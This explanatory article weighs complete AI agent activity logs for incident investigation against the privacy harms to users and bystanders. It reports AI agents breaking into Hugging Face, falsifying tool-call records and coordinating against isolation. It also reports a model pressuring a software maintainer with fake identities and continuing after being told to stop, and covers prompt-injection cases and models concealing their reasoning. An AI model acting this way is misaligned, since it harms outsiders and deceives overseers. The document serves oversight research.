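# Logging AI agents for oversight without creating a surveillance record

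## What does an AI agent's log contain?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions through tools, such as a web browser, a code shell, an email account or a payment card. While the agent works, the software around it usually writes an activity log, a stored record of the agent's inputs, reasoning, actions and outputs. Engineers use the log to find faults. It matters even more after an incident (an event in which the use of an agent directly or indirectly causes harm) because, as *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) points out, there is no colleague to question once the session ends. The log also describes the people the agent worked for and others it came across. Anyone who runs agents therefore has to decide how much of their activity to record, how long to keep the record and who can read it.

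Consumers already have agents of this kind. In November 2026 Google began rolling out a mode of its Gemini assistant that calls businesses, books appointments and pays for purchases. It draws on the user's emails, calendar, passwords, photos, files and payment cards (Newsroom America, *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries*, 2026). Adults in the United States can also find a doctor and book a visit inside Gemini through Zocdoc, a marketplace for medical appointments (HLTH, *Zocdoc and Google Bring Real-Time Healthcare Appointment Booking to Gemini*, 2026). Clinics are still deciding how to respond to patients' agents. In *Patients' AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling*, Bruce (2026) reports that a hospital system's chief AI officer thinks health systems will have to block these agents or build their own.

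### The agent loop

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition, in which an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A language model only produces text. A second program, which engineers call the runtime, harness or scaffold, turns that text into action.

In the design that Pirch and colleagues describe, the runtime receives an instruction and then gathers earlier conversation, saved facts about the user and descriptions of the available tools. It puts this background and the instruction at the top of a message list and sends the list to the model. The model may first write a reasoning trace (also called its chain of thought), the text it produces while working out what to do. Then it either gives a final answer or makes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its inputs.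 The runtime carries out the call, adds the result to the list and sends the whole list back to the model. The cycle stops when the model signals that it has finished or the run reaches a step limit. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports that runs range from a handful of calls to thousands of steps.

An activity log is roughly a saved copy of that message list, with facts about each step attached. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) sorts the contents into the model's inputs, its outputs, tool results, and data such as times and error codes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) would also include the inputs and outputs of the system's other parts, such as a filter that screens web pages or a second model that checks the first one's answers.

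### An appointment at a clinic

Suppose a user, Dana, asks her assistant to find her doctor's referral to a neurologist in her email, find a clinic with a free morning, book an appointment and pay the deposit. The log might contain eleven entries.

| | Entry | Metadata | Content | People other than Dana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Background loaded | Time, session number, agent and model version, list of tools | The developer's standing instructions; Dana's saved address, birth date and insurer | None |
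| 2 | Instruction | Time, user number | Dana's request, in her words | Her doctor |
| 3 | Call to the email tool | Time, tool name, call number | Search words: "referral", "neurology" | None |
| 4 | Result from the email tool | Time, status, size | Full text of three emails: the referral letter (suspected epilepsy), a message in which Dana's sister describes her own seizures, a complaint from Dana's manager about sick days | Doctor, sister, manager |
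| 5 | Reasoning trace | Time, amount of text | A passage weighing the suspected diagnosis, the sister's history and the manager's complaint, and settling on a Thursday | Sister, manager |
| 6 | Visit to a clinic's website, with the result | Time, tool name, status | Page address, screenshot, names and photographs of the neurologists, free times | Clinic staff |
| 7 | Call to the clinic's booking form | Time, tool name, call number | Dana's name, birth date, insurer and reason for the visit; the neurologist she will see | Neurologist |
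| 8 | Result from the booking form | Time, status | Confirmation, with the name and direct line of a receptionist | Neurologist, receptionist |
| 9 | Call to the payment tool | Time, tool name, call number | Name of the clinic, $80, a code standing for Dana's card | None |
| 10 | Result from the payment tool | Time, status | Receipt | None |
| 11 | Reply to Dana | Time, amount of text, reason the run ended | Summary of the booking and the payment | Neurologist |

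A real log would be longer, with reasoning before most of the calls and a screenshot for every page. Even in this short one, seven of the eleven entries concern somebody besides Dana, and at least five other people appear: her doctor, her sister, her manager, a neurologist and a receptionist. None of them asked an agent to do anything. The sister's seizures are in the log because her email to Dana about them happened to match a search, although the agent could have booked the appointment without it.

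### Metadata and content

Metadata are facts about an event, such as its time, the session, the model version and the tool called. Content is the words, files, pages and images that passed through the agent. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, explains that metadata fields are regular because the logging software fixes them in advance, while content is mostly free text that depends on the task. A company can therefore strip or mask a metadata field by its name, but it is much harder to find every sentence in entries 4 and 5 that concerns Dana's sister.

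OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common formats for monitoring software, makes the same distinction in a widely shared logging format. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets out what to record each time a program calls a model or a tool. The standard fields include the names of the model and the tool, the conversation's number and the amount of text. Prompts, replies, tool arguments and tool results are optional, and the conventions, which are still in development, advise against capturing the model's instructions, inputs and outputs by default. Under those defaults, entry 3 would include the name of the email tool but not the search words. A developer who wants the content can store it separately and put only a reference in the log. OpenTelemetry recommends this for live systems with sensitive data because it allows different access rules for each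 part.

Kainan and Hershman, who work for the software company JFrog, start from the opposite default and want the session log to be as complete as the runtime can make it, including prompts, chain of thought, tool arguments and results. Their worked example is a coding agent that adds a limit to a company's ordering system. Most of the content in that setting is source code, which makes complete logging easier to justify than it would be for an agent working in someone's inbox.

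OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, can display a log with the content hidden. OpenClaw's *Sessions* describes a progress view that shows each tool's name and whether the call succeeded, but leaves out prompts, arguments and results. In that view, an engineer checking Dana's errand would see an email search, a page visit, a booking and a payment, all successful. The engineer could confirm that the agent paid only once, but couldn't find out which clinic got the money or why the agent chose it.

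The distinction between metadata and content is useful, but metadata can also be sensitive. If the booking tool were Zocdoc's connection to Gemini, its name alone would reveal that Dana had sought medical care, and the time next to it would show when.

### Where the copies are

Dana's eleven entries are spread across more than one file. Each time the model runs, the runtime sends the message list to the model provider, the company that runs the model. In Dana's errand the model runs five times: once to call the email tool, once to reason and open the clinic's site, once to book, once to pay and once to reply. The three emails are in the list for the last four runs, so the provider receives the sister's message four times.

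The runtime can record the most, because it assembles the list and carries out the calls. OpenClaw's *Session state on disk* describes two layers of storage. One is a small table of metadata with the session number, the last activity and a count of text used, and the other is a transcript of the conversation and the tool calls. The user may see much less than this on screen, so Dana may never learn that the agent opened her sister's email. Pirch and colleagues warn that sensitive data may turn up in intermediate messages that nobody meant to display.

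The operators of an agent's tools also keep records. The email company can log the search, the clinic has the booking and the card network has the payment. None of them has the reasoning that connects these events. Wang and colleagues find that logs captured at such outside services usually contain less context about the agent, so somebody has to match them to the right run afterwards. But a tool's operator may hold facts that the agent's own log lacks. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a browser in which the user or the agent accepted a website's data policy during an earlier session.

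The fourth place is the user's own device. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, saves whatever passes through a tool, such as file contents, command output and pasted text, to a transcript on the user's disk. The transcript is unencrypted and protected only by the operating system's file permissions. If the agent reads a file of passwords, the transcript will contain them. Under its standard terms for business customers, Anthropic also retains data for a limited period, so one session can exist in two places under two sets of rules. Deleting Dana's log would mean dealing with all of these copies, several of which belong to organisations she has had no direct contact with.

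### Who wants to read it

Dana might want the log to check what the agent told the clinic about her. The deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to use, needs it when she complains about a charge. The developer, which builds the model or the agent, wants to know whether the fault will recur for other users. For Gemini, Google is both. A regulator may ask for the log to see whether a company met its duties, since the EU's AI Act, for example, obliges some providers to report serious incidents. An injured third party, such as another patient whose appointment the agent cancelled by mistake, might also want it.

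Police may want the log for an investigation that has nothing to do with the agent. If Dana crashes her car a week later, entry 4 would show investigators whether she had been warned about seizures.

Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that different readers of a log need different things. Developers need the detailed sequence of steps, while affected outsiders may need only the action that involved them, the authority the agent claimed, the name of the responsible organisation and a way to get a correction. They say a single record rarely serves everyone, because a full one may expose sensitive data and a summary may omit the evidence somebody needs to dispute a decision. They propose separate views for separate roles, all tied to the same action number and source record. There is little public sign of this so far. Of the 63 research papers and technical documents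 they examined, 37 clearly described some kind of monitoring record and one clearly described a way for people to contest what an agent had done. The count would miss any procedures that companies have but do not publish.

Narrower views of the log help the outsider with a simple complaint, but they do not help much when nobody knows what went wrong. To find out why an agent acted as it did, an investigator usually has to read the messages it received and the reasoning it wrote. These are often the most private entries, and the ones Dana and her sister would least like a stranger to see.

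Suppose the $80 went to a fraudster because one of the three emails contained a hidden instruction naming a fake clinic. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and Ezell and colleagues list unauthorised purchases among its likely results. Every metadata field in Dana's log would look normal, since the search, the booking and the payment all succeeded. The hidden instruction would be in entry 4, next to the sister's medical history. Entry 5 may show the agent deciding to follow it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* notes that an agent's intent often appears in its reasoning before it appears in its actions.

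### When a log becomes a surveillance record

A surveillance record is a store of information about people's activity that is detailed enough, and kept long enough, for somebody to search it for purposes other than its original one. Logs can vary in how detailed they are, how long they are kept, how easily they can be searched and how much they are reused.

A log's level of detail depends mostly on how much content it holds. The longer a log is kept, the more it reveals about the user. A reader could learn from one booking that Dana saw a neurologist, while two years of bookings, purchases and replies would cover her health, money, travel and most of her family. Users sometimes want long records themselves. Willison (2025) reported having 379 megabytes of Claude Code logs on one machine, complained that the software deletes them after a month, and published a setting that postpones the deletion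 by 274 years.

Nobody would read 379 megabytes of text by hand, but programs can analyse it, so its bulk protects people much less than the bulk of older kinds of paperwork did. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* covers "scanners", which are automated methods for detecting patterns in logs, and much of the work that Wang and colleagues survey is about turning raw agent records into something a program can analyse. Researchers developed these methods to find faults in agents, but a company could use similar ones to list every user whose email mentions epilepsy.

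Whether someone is using a log for a new purpose depends on who they are and why they open it. An engineer who reads Dana's entries to trace a double payment is using them for their original purpose. If Dana's employer provided the assistant and could search its logs, a manager who used them to find staff who had been looking for doctors would be using them for a new one. A surveillance record can also build up unintentionally, because engineers may switch on full logging to fix a bug and then leave it on.

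## What do investigators need from the log after an incident?

If a hidden instruction in an email causes Dana's assistant to send $80 to a fraudster, the receipt may be enough to get her a refund, but it doesn't show why the theft succeeded. The email tool may lack a filter for planted instructions, the assistant may have more freedom to spend than its tasks require, or the model may have treated a stranger's text as Dana's request. Each fault requires a different fix, so investigators need records that show which faults were present.

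Ezell and colleagues set out which records can reveal which causes of an incident. They borrow from aviation, where investigators treat an accident as the end of a chain that runs from the airline's practices to the last mistake in the cockpit.

### Causes, and the records that reveal them

System factors are design and development choices that stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data and feedback, the learning method, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the scaffold. Even the developer can find it hard to identify such causes. When an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering, the company's best guess was that several changes had combined badly, although each had looked beneficial alone.

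Contextual factors are specific to the task, such as an unclear user request, a tool with too many permissions, or a web page containing planted instructions. In an example from Ezell and colleagues, a customer service agent offers generic advice whenever a usage limit stops it from looking up the customer's orders.

Cognitive errors are failures in what the agent does with its inputs, and the framework divides them into observation, understanding, decision-making and action. Dana's assistant might overlook a warning on the clinic's page, mistake planted text for her instruction, choose a clinic without comparing others, or type the wrong date into the form. The term refers to observable flaws in the agent's behaviour and does not imply that the model thinks like a person.

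The table condenses one by Ezell and colleagues that matches records to causes. The last column adds where each record would be for Dana's errand.

| Record | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors | In Dana's case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt | Yes | No | No | Entry 1 |
| User's prompts | No | Yes | No | Entry 2 |
| External information, such as emails and web pages | No | Yes | No | Entries 4, 6, 8 and 10 |
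| Logs of scaffold components, such as filters | Yes | No | No | Outside the eleven entries |
| Reasoning traces | Yes | Yes | Yes | Entry 5 |
| Responses and actions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Entries 3, 6, 7, 9 and 11 |
| Metadata | Yes | Yes | Yes | Every entry |
| System documents, change logs and code | Yes | No | No | The developer's files |
| Settings and access to the model, mainly for re-running the incident | Yes | Yes | Yes | The developer, with the model version in entry 1 |
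| Tool details, such as permissions, stored data and errors | No | Yes | No | Partly in the log, partly with the tools' operators |

A "yes" in the table means only that the record can help, so metadata get the same rating as reasoning traces. Metadata help investigate every kind of cause because they record when each step happened and which version of the system took it. The table links external information only to contextual factors, which seems too strict, because an investigator can hardly decide that an agent misunderstood an email without reading it.

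*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on an attack against an agent should contain. It extends the earlier list to include what the agent reads from and writes to its long-term memory, which tasks it delegates, and the messages it exchanges with other agents. If an attacker planted a false "preferred clinic" in the assistant's memory in March and the assistant used it in July, the July log would show only a saved fact like any other, so the investigator would need the record of who or what wrote it.

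*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) adds organisational context to what investigators need, such as design changes after release, the safeguards in place and how staff approved a decision. These records are about the company and need not contain much about its users.

### What the public record left out about EchoLeak

Ezell and colleagues try out their framework on EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Researchers at Aim Labs found that an attacker could get Copilot to reveal confidential data by emailing a user hidden instructions, without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it. The public advisories describe what could happen but leave out the sensitive details needed to pinpoint how and why the agent complied.

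Public information shows that the scaffold failed twice, first by letting the malicious email in and then by not stopping the confidential data from leaving. The reasons are unclear because Microsoft has not published the full design of those defences. An investigator would need the system documentation and the change logs, including those for the later patch, to find out why they failed.

The attacker's request was also clearly in an inbox that Copilot could read. But outsiders know little about what wording makes such an email succeed. To find out, they would need a detailed activity log with the email, the intermediate prompts and the agent's outputs.

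The model may have mistaken the hidden command for a user's request, or it may have recognised the command as malicious and complied anyway. The outputs would look the same in both cases, so the reasoning trace is the record most likely to show which happened. Clearer labels on untrusted text might prevent that mistake, but would do much less to stop a model that knowingly complies with an attack.

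Ezell and colleagues point out that the same material would let investigators assess whether the patch was adequate and measure the remaining risk.

### What goes in the report and what the company keeps

Ezell and colleagues want only some of this in every incident report. Each report would give the exact model and system version, links to public documentation, harmless settings such as the random seed, and a description of the tools. It could also include parts of the activity log, with sensitive material removed.

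The developer and deployer would keep the rest and produce it if an investigator asks. This includes the complete inputs and outputs of every component, matched to times and to anonymised user and session numbers. It also includes details of the agent's use of each tool, such as the contents of a shopping cart before and after the agent used it. A severe incident might justify access to the scaffold's code or to the model itself, perhaps on the company's premises.

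The report on Dana's $80 might explain that the assistant paid an account named in an email. The company would share the emails, which mention her sister's seizures, only if an investigator needed them. This division is sensible, though somebody has to decide what to remove before anyone knows the cause, and the planted instruction might be in the paragraph that looks most private. Redacted reports are good for counting incidents and spotting patterns, but finding the cause will often require the full log.

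Investigators also need the company to have kept that log. Under a zero data retention contract, it may have nothing to hand over, and Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible. A company can't wait for an alarm before it starts recording, because its own monitors miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of faults in generative AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues, which found that people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents.

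Incidents can take months to discover. In July 2026, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff found it in August, and Anthropic would have lost the record of it by then if it deleted transcripts after six months. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Pustozerova and colleagues similarly worry that the EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may run out before anyone recognises an attack built up in small steps.

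### The break-in at Hugging Face

Two investigations from 2026 show what people can do with nearly complete logs. In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings and the gaps.

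The investigators had two main records. One was a copy of an unsanctioned message board that the agents had set up in OpenAI's software repository, with more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, most of them extremely long. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

The investigators could work out the scale of the incident and how the agents organised themselves from the message board. About 1,200 agents used it, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents' reasoning in the transcripts suggested that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers, and that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned task. By tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them, the investigators could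 follow how one agent's request led to work by another.

The choice of transcripts mattered a lot. OpenAI first supplied about 285, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of that selection, OpenAI ran a simple search for agents that used the board and provided the resulting 1,196 transcripts, which overlapped with the first set. The investigators then took a random sample of 100 messages and looked for their authors. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. An outside investigator who has to accept the company's first selection cannot do that kind of check.

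Even so, the record was incomplete. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because a reset had wiped it. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. Many runs stopped together early on July 12, and METR does not know why.

In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, agents had also interfered with the record of a tool call, so that the transcript showed one command when another had run. The investigators found only obvious, small-scale tests, but could not rule out subtler cases. Developers therefore have good reason to keep the authoritative log where the agent cannot alter it.

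The investigators needed more than a log to answer other questions. They could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. The agreed scope excluded how its training had led to the behaviour. There was also far too much text for three people to read, so they relied on AI agents, using about $400,000 of computing credit. They found that these agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent in the transcript. One summary did not make clear that the agent it described had acted maliciously and deceptively.

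### The Mythos 5 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered an incident through network monitoring. On July 28, 2026, its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The alert did not show what the agents were doing, so staff turned to the transcripts. AISI's *Incident Report* states that a review of all 122 runs found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of those 10 runs involved its model Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious run, the model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer.

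The institute could tell from the transcripts what the agents had done, but it could not be certain when the model had understood that it was acting in the real world. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting simulated "personas". If that mistake caused the attack, clearer information about the target should have prevented it.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On a long task, software periodically condenses the model's earlier work into a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model carry on, with simulated tools and no internet connection, or asked it directly about the target.

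After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it continued attacking in every observed run, even with 16 additions. When the researchers also added an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The mistaken belief in the trace was therefore not enough to explain the attack.

Järviniemi and colleagues think that the model engaged in "motivated reasoning", because its invalid arguments always favoured the conclusion that let it continue. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers also use such files. An investigator with only the original transcript might well have accepted the simpler explanation of a misunderstanding. To investigate further, the team needed the model's inputs, a working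 copy of the model and a simulation of its tools.

The investigators also needed new runs, because a log of a single incident could not show whether the behaviour was a one-off. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs.

The team had no information about the model's training, so its account of the deeper cause is tentative. The team also tested only cybersecurity tasks. Replays may become less useful, too. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the reconstruction because it was too aware of being in a simulation for them to trust the results.

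Access worked much as Ezell and colleagues recommend. A few researchers at the institute and Anthropic could analyse the unredacted transcripts, while a larger group saw redacted versions. But both investigations examined test runs with no customer. The logs contained traces of outsiders, such as the maintainer, but nothing like Dana's inbox. The investigations are therefore good evidence of how much a complete log can explain, but much weaker evidence that collecting one from every user is justified.

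### How far can an investigator trust a reasoning trace?

Järviniemi and colleagues write that analysing the chain of thought was crucial to understanding the incident. They concede that it is unclear how to verify a reasoning trace, since it comes from the model under investigation. The trace gave them an explanation to test, and the replay showed that explanation to be inadequate.

Ezell and colleagues mention two earlier findings as reasons for caution about reasoning traces. Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produces its answer. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that penalising a model for reasoning about how to cheat can lead it to hide the behaviour. Traces are therefore likely to be more useful to investigators if the developer has not trained the model to make them look good.

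The Hugging Face case gives some support to this. The agents put a lot of effort into falsifying their tool calls but seemed to put little into manipulating their chains of thought. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. Here the reasoning may have been more reliable than the record of actions, which people usually treat as the hard evidence. OpenAI now examines both more closely, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

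A newer problem is that the trace may contain very little. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. Investigators should therefore be careful about clearing a model because its trace looks innocent. In the Mythos 5 replays, the share of attacking runs with any explicit reasoning about harm ranged from 11% to 57% across the models that attacked.

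This weakens the case for storing traces but does not defeat it. The institute's December report also finds that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning, and without traces the investigators at OpenAI would have had much less evidence of why the agents attacked. But traces that are less useful as evidence still intrude on privacy just as much. Entry 5 contains Dana's suspected epilepsy and her sister's seizures whether or not those sentences affected the booking. It is therefore better to keep traces for a short default period, extended when something goes wrong, than to archive them permanently. If newer models' traces contain less and less useful reasoning, even the short period will become harder to justify.

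### Which records explain the most?

The ranking below is a judgement based on these cases, and a different kind of incident could change the order.

1. **Actions and their results, in full.** They establish what happened, and investigators test other explanations against them. The harm is usually in what the agent sent, bought or changed.
2. **What the agent read.** A planted instruction, a misleading page or an ambiguous request will be here. Nobody can faithfully re-run an incident without it.
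3. **Reasoning traces.** They are often the quickest way to a plausible motive and sometimes the only one. They rank below the inputs because they can be wrong about the cause, as in the Mythos 5 case, or missing altogether.
4. **The exact model version, its settings and a way to run it.** These let investigators test an explanation instead of just finding one that fits. They expose little or nothing about users, but a replay also needs the inputs.
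5. **System documents, change logs and records from components such as filters.** They matter most when the same fault affects many users, or when somebody has to judge whether a repair will work. For a single strange purchase they may explain very little.
6. **Metadata on their own.** They help people notice an incident, as the network alert did at the institute, and put its events in order. They rarely reveal why an agent did something.

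## How can a complete log harm the people in it?

The records most useful for explaining an incident also contain the most information about Dana, her sister and everyone else the agent came across. People can be hurt if a stranger steals those records, or if the company that collected them uses them for a new purpose.

### Theft and accidental exposure

A thief who finds passwords or access keys in a log can use them to get into other systems. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had issued an access key to Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* (November 2026) confirms that an attacker obtained this key. It opened a store of coding agents' logs, and David explains in *Fireworks AI Breach* (2026) that some of those logs contained unredacted credentials. The attacker used these to get further into Cursor's systems and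 plant a fake copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in its marketplace. Rojas reports in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (2026) that this exposed up to 5,000 developers to an attempted backdoor.

According to Foma (2026), a blog apparently written by an AI agent, Cursor said the credentials belonged to less than 0.01% of customers. A few careless entries therefore put thousands of other people at risk. Cursor also said most of the logs dated from 2025, so the attacker would have found far fewer if the company had deleted logs after six months.

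The same breach at Fireworks exposed chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of workspaces at Notion, a maker of note and document software. Most of the transcripts were "unattributable", according to Arghire (2026), in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*. A separate attack in October exposed agent logs from Warp, another coding company. Warp's chief executive estimated that the attack may have affected roughly 1% of users, according to Bot Mutiny's *Warp Breach Exposes AI Agent Logs, Telemetry* (2026). Warp's website lists at least 800,000 users, so 1% would be about 8,000 people.

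Companies sometimes expose chat logs by mistake. Chat & Ask AI, a popular chatbot app, misconfigured its database. An independent researcher told 404 Media, for *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*, that this gave access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. The messages included questions about suicide, stored with each user's complete chat history. OECD's *AI Apps on Apple App Store Leak Data of Millions of Users* (2026) instead counts 406 million records from more than 18 million users. In October 2026, Cybernews researchers found another exposed data store, belonging to the AI service 302.ai, with more than 144,000 chat logs. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed any malicious access.

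Only the Cursor case includes a documented attack that used the logs' contents. The others show how often such stores are exposed to strangers. Leaking an agent's log would also be worse than leaking a chat history, because the log can include the user's emails and files.

### Reuse

The stolen Cursor logs seem to have had a second purpose, which was training models. Foma notes that the logs came from sessions outside Cursor's Privacy Mode, that Cursor was allowed to train models on those sessions, and that it had deliberately shared the log store with Fireworks.

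Companies can also use logs for purposes other than training. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) lists business research and targeted advertising among the uses that AI companies make of conversations, and cites Meta and OpenAI for the advertising. Once a company has paid to collect and store a log, using it again costs very little. Dana might accept a log so that somebody can trace a missing $80, then start seeing advertisements for epilepsy treatments. The paper's examples concern conversations in general, so they show that companies have a reason to reuse what they store, but not that they advertise from logs kept only for safety. Courts can also order a company to hand over its logs.

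### Inference from small details

A reader can infer facts that nobody wrote in the log. A repeat prescription, a cancelled swimming class and a question about driving rules would each reveal little about Dana, but together they would suggest epilepsy.

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, studied the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users explicitly described themselves, then asked Llama 3.3, an openly available model, to guess each person's country, gender and age group. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. The first 5% of a history contained most of the signal for country and gender. Among 212 Indian volunteers who also shared their Google and YouTube records, chats were especially useful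 for inferring age, education and voting preference, while searches revealed more about religion and income.

Wrong guesses can also harm people. The model mistook half of the women for men and misidentified about half of the Pakistani users, often as American or British. It did not correctly identify the age group of anyone aged 45 or over. People who fit its stereotypes lose their privacy, while others may get a false profile that they don't know about and can't correct. Current models are well ahead of Llama 3.3 and probably guess better.

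### People who never agreed

Dana could at least have read the assistant's terms before using it, but her sister had no such chance and can't ask anyone to delete a record she doesn't know exists.

Businesses record outsiders in the same way. *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026) reports that coding agents had put more than 13,000 screenshots into public code repositories. Some of the screenshots showed customer records. Those customers had no reason to expect that a company's coding agent would take screenshots of their details.

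AI notetakers raise a similar problem in meetings, where one participant can switch one on and record everyone. *Privacy Considerations with AI Tools*, a guide by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, warns that using a notetaker to transcribe every video meeting might pose particular risks to journalists and activists.

### Self-censorship

People can change what they do when they know that somebody may later read a log of it. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) compared traffic to 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles before and after the June 2013 revelations about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Views fell immediately, and the longer-term trend also turned down. The study concerned fear of a government, so it is only indirect evidence about company logs.

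Zaman and Garimella's data, however, suggest that people readily disclose personal information to chatbots. Of 1.24 million messages, 34.5% contained personal information, and the median user had disclosed some within the first 14% of their history. But these people were willing to donate their chats for payment, so they may be less guarded than most. A log also can't show the questions that someone decided not to ask. Holding back questions would probably most hurt those with the most to hide from somebody close to them, such as a person planning to leave a violent partner, who could use an assistant's help.

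### Why removing names is not enough

Deleting only names, addresses and account numbers doesn't make a log anonymous, because people can be recognised from combinations of ordinary facts. Dana's manager, who wrote one of the emails in entry 4, would still recognise her from the rest of the log.

Sidhu and colleagues cite *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that attackers can recover sensitive information from pseudonymised data. Xin and colleagues used a commercial Microsoft tool to remove personal identifiers from medical case descriptions. They then simulated an attacker who knew three facts about a patient, worded differently from the record, and used software to find the record closest in meaning. The attacker could still infer 74% of the information. However, the descriptions came from medical exam questions, and a real attacker might not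 start with three correct facts.

The study by Pham and colleagues is closer to agent logs because it includes real prompts that developers wrote to coding agents, mainly Claude Code. The researchers removed file paths, web addresses, usernames and project names. They treated the most recent quarter of the conversations as anonymous and tried to match them by meaning to earlier conversations from known users. They linked at least one conversation to the right person for 50–75% of about 30 developers, and wrongly matched no more than 10% of the people who were not in the earlier data. Among 500 to 1,500 general chatbot users, they correctly matched up to 10%. Rewriting the prompts to disguise the author's style made little difference.

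This attack needs earlier conversations tied to the user's identity, and it became less effective as those conversations aged. Pham and colleagues also count someone as identified if a single conversation is linked to them. But a provider already has the earlier conversations of customers who switch to an anonymous mode.

Other attackers need only the text and a search engine. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) wrote 822 synthetic interviews based on real people with public web pages and asked AI models to identify those people. The best models named the right person just under half the time. Wen and Li then masked names in a sample of 143 interviews, and at least one model still succeeded on 85.3% of them. Automatic masking changed only 0.42% of the characters, because the clues were mostly in ordinary phrases, such as a job described next to a project.

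That 85.3% overstates the risk to an ordinary person. Wen and Li drew the sample from interviews that at least one model had already identified, and everyone in it had a public profile. When they tried 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published without names, they found 43 matches (3.4%), which they couldn't check because they had no list of true identities. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 30 ChatGPT conversations selected as privacy-relevant, and it correctly named one person. Most of the other conversations only narrowed the search to a broad group.

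Even a low success rate matters when an attempt is cheap. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, spent between $1 and $4 per profile. Their agent identified 226 of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News after the researchers had removed direct identifiers, although these users had linked their LinkedIn pages and were easier to find than most. At those prices, a thief could try 10,000 transcripts for $10,000 to $40,000. The Notion transcripts that looked unattributable may therefore be traced to people later. Failed attempts can also do harm. When Wen and Li's models had seen the right name but chosen somebody else, they named a specific wrong person 81.6% of the time.

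Deleting names still keeps a casual reader from identifying the people in a log, and better redaction can protect them further. But conversation logs also need limits on who can read them and how much a company keeps, as *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) argues.

### The log as a measure of the employee

When an employee uses an agent at work, the log records her activity as well as the agent's. Its timestamps show when she started, how long she took to reply and whether she worked late. Its content shows what she didn't know, how often she had to correct the agent and perhaps what she said about her boss. Her employer can learn all this without extra monitoring software, and she may not be free to refuse to use the agent.

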